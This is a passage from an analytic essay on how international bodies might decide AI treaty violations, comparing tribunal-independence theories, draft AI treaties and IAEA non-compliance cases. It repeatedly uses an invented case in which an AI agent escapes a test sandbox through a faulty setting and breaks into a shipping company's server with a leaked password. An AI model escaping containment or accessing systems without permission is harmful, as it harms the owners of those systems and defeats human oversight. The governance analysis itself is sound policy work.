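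Posner and Yoo's theory starts from the idea that a tribunal can supply information even without a world government to enforce its rulings. In the nineteenth century, the United States and Mexico agreed on the Rio Grande as part of their border. Under their treaties, the border moved with the river if the banks eroded slowly, but stayed put if the river jumped to a new channel. After a flood in 1864, they disagreed about which had happened. Posner and Yoo imagine that each side's scientists favour their own government and that either side might hide old records. A neutral tribunal can demand the records and hire its own scientists.

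The losing state then complies if it expects future adjudication to benefit it more than compliance harms it. Arbitrators who want more work therefore look for an answer that both states can accept. Judges with secure posts have less reason to do so, and may follow moral ideals or the interests of other states instead. The river case does not illustrate this well, since the United States rejected the award and claimed that the arbitrators had disobeyed their instructions.

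To test the theory, Posner and Yoo gave each tribunal one point for each of five features of independence, such as compulsory jurisdiction and fixed terms, and compared the scores with usage and compliance. For the trade bodies, the compliance figure is the share of disputes that ended in full concessions, including settlements.

| Tribunal | Independence (0–5) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| One-off arbitration | 0 | 44–94% |
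| Panels under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor | 0 | 38% |
| ICJ, by special agreement or under a particular treaty | 2 | 72% |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | 3 | 4% |
| ICJ, compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 40% |
| European Court of Justice | 4 | 82% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 4 | 80% |
| WTO | 5 | 66% |

The table as a whole hardly supports Posner and Yoo. They exclude the two European courts because Europe has a political community that resembles a state. They discount the WTO's lead over GATT because states may have brought easy cases first when trade law expanded into services and intellectual property. In a smaller study of disputes between the European Union and the United States, the lead was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for such cases.

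The remaining evidence is mainly arbitration and the contrast within the ICJ. The range for arbitration is wide because compliance information exists for only 220 of 467 cases. States complied in 206 of those 220, which is 94% of the known cases but 44% of the total if every unknown case was a refusal. The ICJ contrast may reflect the states more than the judges, since a government that agrees to litigate a particular dispute has usually accepted that it might lose. Posner and Yoo acknowledge this selection problem. They say that if it is bad enough, they can make only the weaker claim, which is easier to accept, that there is no evidence that independent tribunals are superior.

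They also praise the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, a dependent body that resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims. Unusually, though, a foreign bank held Iranian assets to pay its awards, so American claimants did not have to rely on Iran's goodwill.

Helfer and Slaughter reply that Posner and Yoo attack a view that nobody holds. Independence was one of thirteen factors in Helfer and Slaughter's earlier checklist for effective courts, and Posner and Yoo's comparison leaves out access and embeddedness, which might explain the results better. Helfer and Slaughter also point out that governments keep creating and using independent tribunals, although on Posner and Yoo's theory governments have no rational interest in doing so.

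Their explanation is that independent tribunals make states' promises more credible. If state A promises to contain its AI agents, other states will believe it more readily when A cannot choose the judge after an escape. An independent tribunal makes it more likely that a violation will be detected and publicly identified, which exposes A to sanctions and damages its reputation as a treaty partner. People inside A who want safer laboratories can also use a judgment to put pressure on their government. This does not require a world police force, but A must care about its reputation or have critics at home who can speak out.

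Helfer and Slaughter expect independent tribunals to be most useful when a treaty requires large changes in national practice, protects a shared resource or creates rights for private parties. For example, two states in a dispute over migratory fish might agree on a generous catch for both, leaving less for everyone else. A tribunal that depends on those two states would be under pressure to approve the agreement. Helfer and Slaughter accept that dependent tribunals may work just as well in purely bilateral disputes, because each state can retaliate directly against the other.

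They still want governments to have some control over judges. Under what they call *constrained independence*, governments draft precise rules, influence appointments, control the budget and can correct an interpretation they dislike. In 2001, after an arbitral panel had read a clause on investors broadly, the three governments in the North American Free Trade Agreement issued their own interpretation, and a later panel treated it as binding. Such a correction applies to everyone in future, so it threatens consistency less than a phone call to a judge about a pending case would.

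But the constraints do not affect all states equally. Helfer and Slaughter cite the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, who argues that trade judges could not keep ruling against a powerful member without provoking a political reaction. They add that repeated rulings against poorer countries carry little such risk. An independent AI court would probably face the same pressure in cases involving a developer from a leading state.

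### Few leaders, many bystanders

Posner and Yoo's condition for compliance works poorly when a few states lead. Suppose country A hosts most of the world's advanced developers and therefore expects to be a defendant far more often than a claimant. A ruling that closes its test programme would cost it $2 billion, while access to the tribunal is worth $50 million a year to it, or $500 million over ten years without discounting, so A ignores the ruling. Country C, which is a claimant as often as a defendant, might face a cost of $200 million and also value its access at $500 million, so it obeys. The tribunal could decide both cases correctly and still change only C's conduct.

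This partly supports giving A more control over the judges, as Posner and Yoo would. But more control won't make A a frequent claimant, and other states gain less from a tribunal whose judges defer to A. A better remedy might be to tie the tribunal to something A wants, such as access to chips or foreign markets. Helfer and Slaughter note that states are less likely to leave a treaty that bundles many benefits than one with a narrow subject.

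If two states lead, an agreement between them resembles the bilateral case in which Helfer and Slaughter accept dependent tribunals. After an escape, each could slow its cooperation or restrict the other's companies. But an agent can harm people in a third country, as it did in B, and the two leaders may prefer to forgive each other. B is then like everyone else who depends on the fish. It also has little power to retaliate, and Posner and Yoo cite a study of trade disputes by the economist Chad Bown in which the injured state's power to retaliate mattered more than the details of the adjudication system. Bystanders therefore need an independent tribunal more than the leaders do, but are the least able to make the leaders obey it.

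Secret evidence weakens both theories, since both depend on tribunals revealing information. A tribunal that cannot get A's test records has only B's account. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain withheld documents from the ICJ on grounds of naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. An AI treaty could instead let judges presume that any records a party withholds would count against it, but A might then be held liable for protecting a real military secret. A safer arrangement would let inspectors read the records inside A's facilities and report only the findings relevant to the case, though B would have to trust inspectors who cannot show it everything they saw.

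### Dividing the work

Since each body is good at something different, a treaty can split the case between them. In one version, engineers find the facts, a council applies the threshold and chooses the consequence, and a court hears A's objections. The court could review only whether the council had the power to act, gave A a hearing and relied on facts that the evidence supports. The council could then consider the troops on the border when it chooses a sanction, but it could not deny that the login happened.

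If governments will accept independence at only one step, it should probably be fact-finding. Server logs expire and the developer may retrain the agent, so a court that receives a distorted record a year later may be unable to correct it. An accurate record also limits the council, because members who wanted to excuse A would have to do so in public after the engineers had reported 4,000 stolen records. Governments may also find independent fact-finding easier to accept, since investigators do not tell them what to do.

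The argument is weaker for a threshold such as "loss of human control", because people who accept the same log can still disagree about whether the threshold was crossed. The independence of whoever applies the threshold therefore matters more. A compromise would be to let the court apply it and the council decide only the consequence. The inspectorate should also be able to open cases itself, in case B is afraid to complain.

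Voting rules can matter as much as the choice of members. If a council of fifteen needs ten votes to adopt the engineers' report, A and five allies can block it. If the report instead takes effect unless ten members vote to reject it, A needs nine allies. World trade law made a larger change of this kind. Under GATT, the losing state could block a panel's report, but WTO members can block one only by consensus, so the winning state would have to agree.

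### Provisional orders and final findings

If the agent is still loose, B cannot wait for any of this. A treaty can let someone issue a provisional order within hours, for example to suspend the test programme for three days, and leave the question of blame for later.

An order of this kind needs much less certainty than a final finding. If *p* is the probability that the complaint is right, *H* the harm that an order would prevent in that case and *C* the cost of an order that turns out to be unjustified, the order is worthwhile when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

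p > C/(C + H)

Suppose a three-day suspension would cost the developer $3 million and, if B is right, prevent $200 million of further damage. The suspension is justified if the probability that B is right is above about 1.5%. A permanent closure that costs $600 million and prevents the same damage requires a probability of 75%. An official who thinks B is 30% likely to be right should therefore order the suspension and refuse the closure.

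The low bar also makes provisional orders easy to abuse. B could file a complaint the week before A's developer launches a rival product, and a timid official could renew the suspension every three days until it amounted to a ban. The order should lapse unless a fuller panel confirms it, and the panel should require stronger evidence at each renewal. A state that complains in bad faith could have to pay compensation. The final decision-makers should also consider the case afresh, because an official who has stopped a programme may be reluctant to find that the suspension was unjustified.

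The law of the sea already divides the work this way. While states are still setting up an arbitral tribunal for their dispute, a standing court in Hamburg can order provisional measures, which the arbitrators may later change or revoke. For AI, the standing body could be a few engineers and a judge on call around the clock. A political council could meet as quickly, but its members might have to wait for instructions from their governments, and A could take advantage of the delay.

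Courts can also act fast in an emergency. In 1999 the ICJ took about a day to order the United States to hold off the execution of a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. Arizona executed him the same day, and in 2001 the Court held that such orders are binding. If an order about an escaped agent were ignored in the same way, the final judgment could be pointless, so the order should go to anyone able to limit the damage, including the companies that host the servers the agent is using. It should also require A's developer to preserve its logs. Preserving them takes almost no effort, so even a weak complaint would justify requiring it.

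## Draft treaties and proposals for AI bodies

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted AI treaties that assign these tasks to particular institutions, but no state has adopted one. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It includes a commentary on each article. MIRI's researchers want a treaty because they think catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Scher and colleagues call many of the draft's numbers guesses and acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. They also published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026.

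### What would count as a violation

The draft bans artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors can hardly test for that ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. They therefore limit training computation, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had already proposed.

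| Training run | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training for a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit, including V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

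Article II also specifies how to count operations, since inspectors could otherwise reach different totals. Chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, and an 8-bit operation takes less work than a 16-bit one. Under the draft, an inspector counts the operations both as performed and as their 16-bit equivalent, and uses the higher total. If an 8-bit operation is worth half a 16-bit one, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations converts to 6 × 10²³, but the run is still illegal because the higher total applies.

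Under the draft, if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". No one has to prove the developer's intent, and Article II does not specify how the developer could rebut the presumption. A company that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a weather model without authorisation would be in the same legal position as one that set out to build a superintelligence. The company could seek an exception beforehand, which the technical body may authorise for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

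These limits leave inspectors little discretion, but they would soon become outdated if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly saving in computation. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could reach it without reporting anything. The draft therefore also restricts research that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. This restores much of the discretion that the numerical limits removed. An official would have to judge whether a paper on faster matrix multiplication "materially advances" AI towards superintelligence, and might conclude in good faith that it only helps weather forecasting.

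### Two governments with vetoes

The draft gives the technical work to a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. An Executive Council oversees the body, appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, which may admit others. Its "proactive" decisions require consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

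If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the computation limits at once, and the change lasts thirty days unless the Council approves it for longer. This resembles a provisional order, except that it changes the rule for everyone instead of stopping one developer. Each member's veto over the technical body seems to apply during the thirty days too, so the Director-General may have less freedom than the article appears to give.

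The draft treats developers who seek approval more strictly than those who train in secret and have a Council member's protection. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from inspectors from both countries, so either country can prevent it. But if a company carries out such a run in secret and the Council considers the matter later, a single member can veto a finding of violation.

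Requiring consensus makes findings less likely, even when every member is honest. Suppose a developer in a third state has clearly violated the agreement, and each council member has an 84% chance of recognising this. If they judge independently, a council of two reaches the finding by consensus 71% of the time. A council of five reaches it 42% of the time by consensus, but would reach it 97% of the time by simple majority. Admitting more governments might make the Council more representative, but each new member could block a correct finding.

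### Who could find a council member in breach

Article XI lets any party complain about possible violations by another. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to help adjudicate, and the Council can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend *Protective Actions* (the draft's term).

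Article III does not require an accused member to step aside. If France complains about an American laboratory, the Council needs the agreement of the United States to find the United States in breach. France might argue that a finding is not a "proactive" decision and so does not require consensus, but the draft provides no other voting rule for findings, and even a majority vote would require both of the Council's two members to agree.

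France would do no better with an inspection. The Council can order a *challenge inspection* (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) only by consensus. The inspected state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but it has a say in choosing them. Even if the technical body had strong evidence from chip records, the United States could veto its decisions.

States could not rely on the International Court of Justice to settle a dispute either. Article XI does not mention the Court, and the commentary does so only when describing the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the article. According to the text on the legal website Lewik, that convention provides for referral to the Court "by mutual consent", so an accused state could refuse even if Article XI copied the provision. The commentary adds that the Executive Council's recommendations could go to the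 UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Executive Council would first have to approve them, and the United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council.

Article XII leaves each state to judge for itself whether the threshold has been crossed, even though this is where a mistake would do the most harm. A party with "credible evidence" of forbidden work towards superintelligence may take Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies the party should first try other measures, such as sanctions. The party must publish a statement of its purpose and targets, but it does not need the Council's permission.

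An attacker needs evidence that the other state's activities aim at superintelligence, and an unauthorised run above the limit is presumed to have that aim. An error in counting FLOP could therefore support the legal case for an air strike, though the attacker would still have to argue that the strike was necessary and proportionate. The Council reviews every Protective Action afterwards, but it can't condemn an attack by a council member without that member's agreement.

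In practice, China would decide whether the United States had violated the agreement, and vice versa. Article X prepares them for this by having each run its own verification programme, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns. Other parties have no such right. Scher and colleagues reason that no agreement can stop a state from taking protective action it considers necessary. They hope that states will wait for a ruling because the deadlines are set in hours and days.

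The arrangement is quite plausible between two powers that can hurt each other, but it gives weaker parties little. It also means that many governments could make the same mistake. If twenty states were able to act and each had a 2% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival was building a superintelligence, there would be a 33% chance of at least one such error in a given year, assuming independent errors. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would spread the power further by equipping a world organisation and every participating nation to halt dangerous AI development anywhere. This would make it harder for a violator's allies to protect it by blocking a decision, but any one government's false alarm could stop a lawful project.

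### Majority votes in the earlier draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a draft treaty that appeared on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article III of the draft provides for a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states that the other parties elect. Each member has one vote, most decisions need a majority, and nobody has a veto. If all fifteen voted, eight could order an inspection in the United States. A conference of all parties would then consider the compliance matters that the council reported.

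The agency under this council would keep the details of declared training runs secret unless it determined that one violated the treaty. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* would then require the agency to give every party enough information to determine whether a violation had occurred. This is a useful check, because a biased finding would be hard to defend to technical staff from many countries. But the parties could also reach different conclusions, and the article has no rule for deciding which one prevails.

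The notes in If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* follow the same chemical weapons model as the later draft. The main difference is in the council. Unlike the later version, the earlier one treats an American violation the same as a Brazilian one, at least on paper. But it would have worked only if the United States and China had accepted that eight other governments could condemn them. Scher and colleagues say that decision-making power in the later draft reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". Under that draft, the United States and China could even amend the agreement for everyone by agreeing between themselves.

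### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states whose oversight systems meet international standards, rather than judge individual companies. Other states would enforce the standards through trade rather than air strikes, by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.

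Under this design, the organisation examines what a government itself does, such as whether it licenses developers, inspects their sandboxes and punishes those that hide accidents. Nobody therefore has to attribute a company's conduct to its government. The organisation also has far fewer decisions to make, because it assesses about two hundred jurisdictions rather than what may be many thousands of AI systems.

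Each decision is much larger, though, and harder to compare with others. Officials could reasonably rank a state with excellent rules and six inspectors above or below one with vague rules and three hundred inspectors. If a country with forty AI developers loses its certificate because its regulator ignored two of them, the other thirty-eight also lose their export markets. That threat might lead the careful companies to demand better supervision of the careless ones, or it might make the organisation reluctant ever to withdraw a certificate.

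The import ban would also affect states unequally, even if they received the same finding. Importers could easily do without goods from a small economy. But if a state supplied most of the world's AI services, the ban would hurt the importers too, and some would look for an excuse not to impose it.

Customs officers would also have to decide whether a product's supply chain "embodies" AI from an uncertified state. For example, a ship's engine built in Norway might contain a valve that an engineer in Korea designed with AI software from such a state. Without a common rule on how much AI is enough, each importing country would set its own threshold.

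### Safety institutes that can call a pause

The *Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would leave the decision to AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced systems. AI development would pause once the institutes determined that its risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable (Existential Risk Observatory, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommended this one, which combines a computation threshold with audits.

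Applying the standard "unacceptable" requires judgment, so institutes from different countries could agree on how often an agent escapes from a test environment and still disagree on whether to pause. The institutes are also government bodies, so ministers who do not want their country's leading AI company to stop work may press the directors to oppose a pause.

How the institutes combine their views could matter more than how good their tests are. Suppose there are five and, on the evidence, each independently has a 30% chance of finding the risk unacceptable. If any one of them can trigger the pause, it happens 83% of the time. If at least three must agree, it happens 16% of the time, and if all five must agree, 0.2% of the time. A treaty that left the voting rule for later would therefore leave largely undecided when a pause happens.

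The conditional treaty could let any one institute order a short pause, like a provisional order, and require a majority to extend it.

### Plans with several institutions

Other proposals list more bodies but describe them in less detail. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests a protocol with four levels of risk. States would not need to coordinate rules for low-risk AI. They would license higher-risk systems, confine very high-risk work to a joint international laboratory, and prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until developers could make it safe. The protocol could include a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance, and a mechanism for settling disputes.

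This proposal comes closest to dividing a case among political, expert and judicial bodies. The hard question is who classifies each system. If the scientific commission only advises, the council could move an ally's system from "very high-risk" down to "higher-risk" before any dispute arises, and the adjudicators would then have to apply the wrong rules. A drafter could prevent this by letting the adjudicators review the classification too.

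*A Narrow Path*, a plan by campaigners to reduce extinction risk, has three phases. The first would prevent superintelligence for twenty years, the second would add international institutions to keep the controls from collapsing, and the third would develop AI under human control. *Local Detours on A Narrow Path* notes that enforcement in the first phase would rely on independent national agencies and corporate oversight as well as a treaty. National agencies would therefore make many of the early decisions, and they might interpret the treaty differently from one another.

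For example, one policy in the plan forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems. In an online discussion, a defender of the plan said this policy covers only "found systems", which a computer arrives at by mathematical optimisation, and leaves most software untouched. A critic asked whether that definition includes nearly every useful AI system, since optimisation also produces the models behind products such as ChatGPT. One agency could follow the wording and regulate all of these systems, while another followed the stated intention and regulated very few.

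Another reader worried that a company might hesitate to shut down its own system because of the expense. He suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown switch and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. This is a sensible addition to a provisional order, although the risk of paying damages might make a regulator with a small budget hesitate too.

An article on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog describes China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a treaty-based body with authority to harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help transfer technology. The article compares four organisational models and favours an organisation of governments in which experts and civil society take part. Authority to monitor compliance would let the organisation establish facts but not necessarily make binding decisions, so it might report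 that an AI agent had escaped and leave its members to debate whether anyone broke the law. It would also be unlikely to have jurisdiction over American developers, because President Trump has rejected global control.

ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a much narrower role for an international body. It argues that governments keep failing because they try to govern AI as a whole, when they need to coordinate only where national systems conflict. On this view, the invented break-in is a suitable case because an agent from A caused harm in B, but a training run that stays inside A might not be. MIRI's researchers would reject that limit because they think a superintelligence would endanger everyone, wherever a company trained it.

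### Agents that interpret the treaty

All of these institutions act through officials, whereas *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that the AI system itself make part of the decision. States would agree on a treaty text and deploy agents that obey their users except where an instruction or action would breach it. Under ordinary monitoring, inspectors may see military or commercial secrets when they check how a state uses its agents. This proposal could reduce that problem because other states would have less need to read an agent's orders if they could verify that it follows the treaty.

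The agent would have to interpret the treaty's text, and the article considers two ways it could do so. In the first, the agent applies the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. These rules start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and let the interpreter consult the drafting history if the meaning is still unclear. In the second, the treaty has its own rules of interpretation and its own arbitral or adjudicatory bodies.

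An agent that has found the shipping company's leaked password should stop at the login page, and no tribunal needs to hear the case. The clause forbids access without the owner's permission, and in ordinary language a working password does not prove that the owner has agreed. If another clause exempts public websites, the context suggests that the drafters wanted to protect everything else. The clause's purpose of preventing break-ins supports the same reading.

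Using the same agent in every state would greatly improve consistency, because copies of one model tend to reason alike. But the copies would also share mistakes. If the model misread "permission", ten thousand agents might each break into a server before anyone could file a complaint. If each state trained its own agents, their interpretations could diverge, and a government would be tempted to train its agents towards the interpretation it prefers.

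An arbitral body could correct such differences by issuing an authoritative interpretation, which developers would have to build into their agents. The treaty would need to set a deadline for the update, and someone would have to test whether the agents' behaviour had changed.

An agent can also read the treaty correctly but get the facts wrong. In a security test, the developer tells the agent that the servers around it belong to the test. Once the agent gets out of the test environment through the faulty setting, it may mistake the shipping company's server for another practice target whose owner has agreed to the attack. No rule for interpreting the treaty would prevent this, because the agent is wrong about where it is.

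*Treaty-Following AI* is mainly about agents that states deploy, so a private company's test falls outside its focus. The paper proposes attributing these agents' acts to the state through an evolving interpretation of the existing articles on state responsibility, and it treats legal personality for the agents as unnecessary. A state could still keep a second set of agents that do not follow the treaty, and other states would need ordinary intelligence or inspections to discover them.

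### The designs compared

A dash means the text leaves that point open. The last three columns cover summaries, abstracts and outlines, which leave more points open than a draft treaty does.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Articles III–IV and notes on XI | Trager and colleagues, abstract | Existential Risk Observatory, summary | *Treaty-Following AI*, abstract and outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
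| Who may complain | Any party | A party, by asking another for clarification | — | — | — |
| Who finds facts | Technical body, inspectors, American and Chinese intelligence | The agency | — | Auditors and safety institutes | The agent |
| Who decides | Council of two; any party before a Protective Action | The agency for declared training runs; council and conference on compliance | International AI Organization | Safety institutes | The agent, perhaps with an arbitral body |
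| Voting rule | Consensus | Majority | — | — | — |
| Standard of proof | "Credible evidence" for Protective Actions; none for a finding of violation | — | — | — | — |
| Review | Council reviews Protective Actions; no appeal from its own findings | Every party can assess the evidence | — | — | Perhaps an arbitral body |
| Consequence | Monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, force | Sanctions, referral to UN bodies | Import bans | Pause in AI development | The agent refuses to act |

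The standard of proof receives the least attention. Even the long MIRI draft sets a standard for an attack but none for the Council's finding that a state broke the agreement. The text would allow one Council member to accept a violation as more likely than not while the other insisted on near certainty.

### The break-in under three designs

Suppose states A and B in the invented case have both joined MIRI's agreement, and neither is on the Council. The break-in does not violate the training limits, so B's lawyers have to look for a violation in the agent's history. They find that the developer in A started with a model from 2025 and, after the agreement took effect, trained it further with 2 × 10²³ FLOP to make it better at finding security holes. That is twice the limit for older models. Unless the developer had an authorised exception, the training was illegal, and the agreement presumes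 that the developer was aiming at superintelligence.

If the further training had used 5 × 10²² FLOP, the company would have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and B could not complain about the training if the company had obtained that approval. The technical body could pause any training still under way if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour. The same escape, with the same 4,000 records, would be evidence of a serious violation in one case and of no violation in the other.

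If B waited for A's explanation before turning to the Council, inspectors could reach the company about six days after the complaint, assuming that the United States and China agreed at once. B could also ask for an inspection immediately. If the Council found a violation, it could make A give up chips, but Article XI does not mention compensation for the shipping company. If A were the United States, B would need American consent for both the inspection and the finding. B's remaining legal option, a Protective Action against an American data centre, would be reckless for a small state.

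Under the certification scheme, the International AI Organization would examine what A's regulator had done before the escape. If the regulator had required a test of every sandbox and the company had faked the results, A might deserve to keep its certificate. If the regulator had never inspected a sandbox, the escape would be good evidence that A's oversight was inadequate, even if the agent had stolen nothing. If A lost its certificate, other states would restrict imports from it. The abstract does not specify whether B could start this process by complaining, how long A would have to improve, or whether A could appeal. The shipping company would again have to seek its money in a national court.

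The safety institutes in the conditional treaty would care less about the stolen records than about how the agent got out. They might see a single wrong setting as a local mistake. But if they tested similar agents and found that one in fifty escaped from properly configured sandboxes, they might judge the risk unacceptable and call a pause. The proposal's summary refers to pausing AI, not punishing one developer, so companies in state C might also have to stop, although their agents had never left a sandbox. A pause would treat the developers alike, but it would not settle whether A had broken any obligation to B.

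## Case histories of political bodies

For decades, councils of governments have decided whether other governments broke the rules on nuclear and chemical weapons, though no state has tried any of these designs on AI. The councils have faced states that kept inspectors out and accused states that had powerful allies, and an AI council would probably face both problems.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

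The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each signs a *safeguards agreement*, which obliges it to declare its nuclear material and admit the agency's inspectors. A state that breaks the agreement is in *non-compliance*, and Article XII.C of the agency's Statute sets out what happens next. Goldschmidt, who used to run the agency's safeguards department, divides the procedure into five steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009).

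1. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, the agency's chief official.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board decides whether the state is in non-compliance.
4. The Board calls on the state to put things right at once.
5. The Board reports the non-compliance to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

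The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency consists of 35 governments. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which draws lessons for AI from five security agreements, reports that 13 have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology and that the agency's members elect the other 22 for two years. The Board can make a finding by a majority of the votes cast, and no government has a veto.

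In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, Findlay (2015) studied all eight non-compliance cases up to that year and found that none had followed the procedure in the IAEA Statute, which is almost automatic as written.

One reason is that the Statute never defines non-compliance. The agency's staff use a numerical threshold internally. A mismatch in a state's records is a "discrepancy", and it becomes an "anomaly" if it involves a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, which is roughly enough for a bomb. But these definitions have no legal status, and an anomaly is only a reason to investigate further. Safeguards agreements also let the Board act when the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, so a state can face action for obstructing verification even if no one has shown that it diverted material.

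Another reason is that officials became reluctant to use the word "non-compliance". Before 2003 the Director General used it for serious cases. Then Iran's secret nuclear work came to light, and the term became politically contentious because a finding of non-compliance would send Iran's case to the Security Council. The agency's lawyers advised that the Director General did not have to use the word and that the Board had discretion over whether to report a state. Since then the staff have written "breach" or "serious concern" and left governments to decide whether a state is in non-compliance. Findlay thinks this protects the staff's reputation for neutrality.

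Their reports are still not neutral, because the wording affects what the Board does. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, had early drafts sent to his office and adjusted their language. Peter Jenkins, Britain's representative on the Board at the time, says ElBaradei openly tried to save governments from a step on Iran that he opposed. The head of an AI inspectorate could do much the same by describing the break-in from state A as "unexpected network activity".

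### Eight cases

The table follows Findlay's comparison, with a short description of each case added.

| State | Undeclared activity | Director General's term | Board's finding | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq (from 1991) | Weapons programme | Non-compliance | Non-compliance | Council already involved |
| Romania (1992) | Plutonium separation under the former regime | Non-compliance (orally) | Non-compliance | For information only |
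| North Korea (from 1992) | Plutonium production | Non-compliance | Non-compliance | Yes |
| Libya (from 2003) | Enrichment programme, bomb designs | Breach | Non-compliance | For information only |
| Iran (from 2003) | Enrichment and other work | Breach | Non-compliance (2005) | Yes (2006) |
| South Korea (2004) | Enrichment and plutonium experiments | Serious concern | None | No |
| Egypt (2005) | Undeclared material and experiments | Matter of concern | None | No |
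| Syria (from 2008) | Reactor | None | Non-compliance (2011) | Yes |

South Korea told the agency in August 2004 that scientists at a research institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers four years earlier. Inspectors then learned of uranium conversion and a plutonium experiment in the 1980s, and of another enrichment experiment that ended in 1981. The government said it had not known about any of this. The Board adopted no resolution. Its chair summed up the discussion and called the failure to report a serious concern, but said the quantities were insignificant.

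The agency's staff noticed scientific publications describing work that Egypt had never declared. Egypt had failed to report materials including 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride (an intermediate product in uranium processing), 3 kg of uranium metal and some imported fuel rods. It had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories between 1990 and 2003. The Board again adopted no resolution.

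### Favouritism or gravity?

Goldschmidt considers both states plainly non-compliant and calls the decisions unfortunate precedents. He points out that South Korea would not admit to the plutonium experiments when the agency asked in 1999, and refused visits to its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. Egypt's defenders said some of the work was decades old and scientists had published it. Goldschmidt replies that if this defence were accepted, any state could excuse a secret experiment by publishing something about it somewhere. Egypt's quantities were small, but the Board did not treat Iran's as trivial when Iran's undeclared experiments had used about 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and 30 kg of uranium metal. Egypt's amounts were roughly a sixth and a tenth of those.

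There is also direct evidence of politics. Findlay reports that South Korea lobbied hard in Washington because it did not want the world to equate it with Iran and North Korea. Officials at the State Department's Korea desk did not want an important ally treated like Iran. At the Board, the American ambassador argued that the violation was not worth reporting.

The argument for the Board is that South Korea's and Egypt's violations were less serious than the ones it reported. Jenkins lists five features of the reported cases: the work related to producing material for bombs, the state kept material from inspectors, it had a policy of concealment, it acted deliberately, and there were grounds to suspect that it wanted to be able to produce nuclear weapons. The South Korean and Egyptian cases had the first two, but Goldschmidt himself accepts that neither showed signs of military involvement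 or a systematic effort to evade safeguards. South Korea also cooperated after its disclosure in 2004, and Egypt cooperated during the agency's investigation.

Romania's case is difficult to reconcile with this defence. After the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the new government revealed that his regime had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. Romania disclosed this voluntarily, the amount was tiny and the people responsible had lost power, yet the Board found non-compliance and informed the Security Council. The activities South Korea disclosed twelve years later were at least as serious. The Board could have reported them to the Security Council "for information only", as it had done with Libya eight months before.

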